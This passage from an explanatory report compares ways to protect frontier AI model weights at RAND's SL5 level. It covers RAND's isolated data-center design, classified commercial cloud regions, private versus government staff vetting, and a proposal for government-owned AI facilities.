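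In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but it now says that builders could start with proven technologies. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author in 2024, is more cautious in a separate policy essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The two positions are compatible if "full use" includes training and a large public service, since RAND's design gives up both. RAND's claim still needs a working prototype to support it, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

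Under this design, a GPU with a backdoor could still read the weights, but partitions and one-way links would leave it fewer ways to send them out. Like the bandwidth limit, this protection depends on who controls the links and the doors, so a specialist operator could run such a site for a lab only if the lab controlled both.

### Classified commercial clouds

For more than a decade, the US government has relied on the view that high security is possible on another company's infrastructure. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a cloud contract reportedly worth $600 million, and Amazon opened a region for top-secret data the following year. Microsoft now runs classified regions too, and in 2024 it made a frontier lab's model, GPT-4, available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection.

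These regions differ from an ordinary cloud in more than their technology. The state investigates the staff, accredits the buildings and can prosecute anyone who leaks. A private lab can copy some of this:

| What protects a classified region | What a private lab can get |
|---|---|
| Government security clearances | Its own background checks, using records open to private employers |
| Government accreditation of the building | The same construction, certified by its own security chief or site manager |
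| An isolated network | The same |
| Encryption devices certified by the NSA for classified data | Commercial devices, with two from different suppliers in a row |
| The Trusted Foundry program for some chips | Access only through government work |
| Criminal penalties for leaking classified information | Trade-secret law and contracts |

Isolation is the easiest item to obtain, and staff vetting is probably the hardest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough for SL5 and say labs may need classified contracts or new legal authority. Thiergart says government clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also depend on many technical staff who are not US citizens. Nevo points to nuclear regulation as a precedent for special screening rules in a private industry. Self-certification is another weak point, because the person who approves the building works for the company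 that wants to use it. The drafters also list that as an open question.

Clearances and state oversight also fail. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked for a contractor when he copied NSA documents in 2013. Nobody outside government can judge whether the classified regions would withstand a top-priority operation by another state, and Nevo's statement about existing facilities makes no exception for them. The classified regions show that a customer can get much stronger protection from a commercial operator than an ordinary cloud offers, but they are not proof of SL5.

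Nevo proposes a mixture of the two models, in which the government would own the most secure AI data centers and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars and would start with small sites that only run models. A lab using these data centers would have to trust the government instead of a cloud company's executives.

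A lab that wants a similar arrangement from a commercial operator should ask for a dedicated, isolated site, no remote administration, and joint control of staff access. These measures would protect it well against outsiders and individual employees of the operator. The CIA has a further protection against Amazon's executives, because the US government can investigate and prosecute them. A lab has only a contract, so if the operator's executives are among its adversaries, its own staff need to control the doors, the management network and the outbound link.
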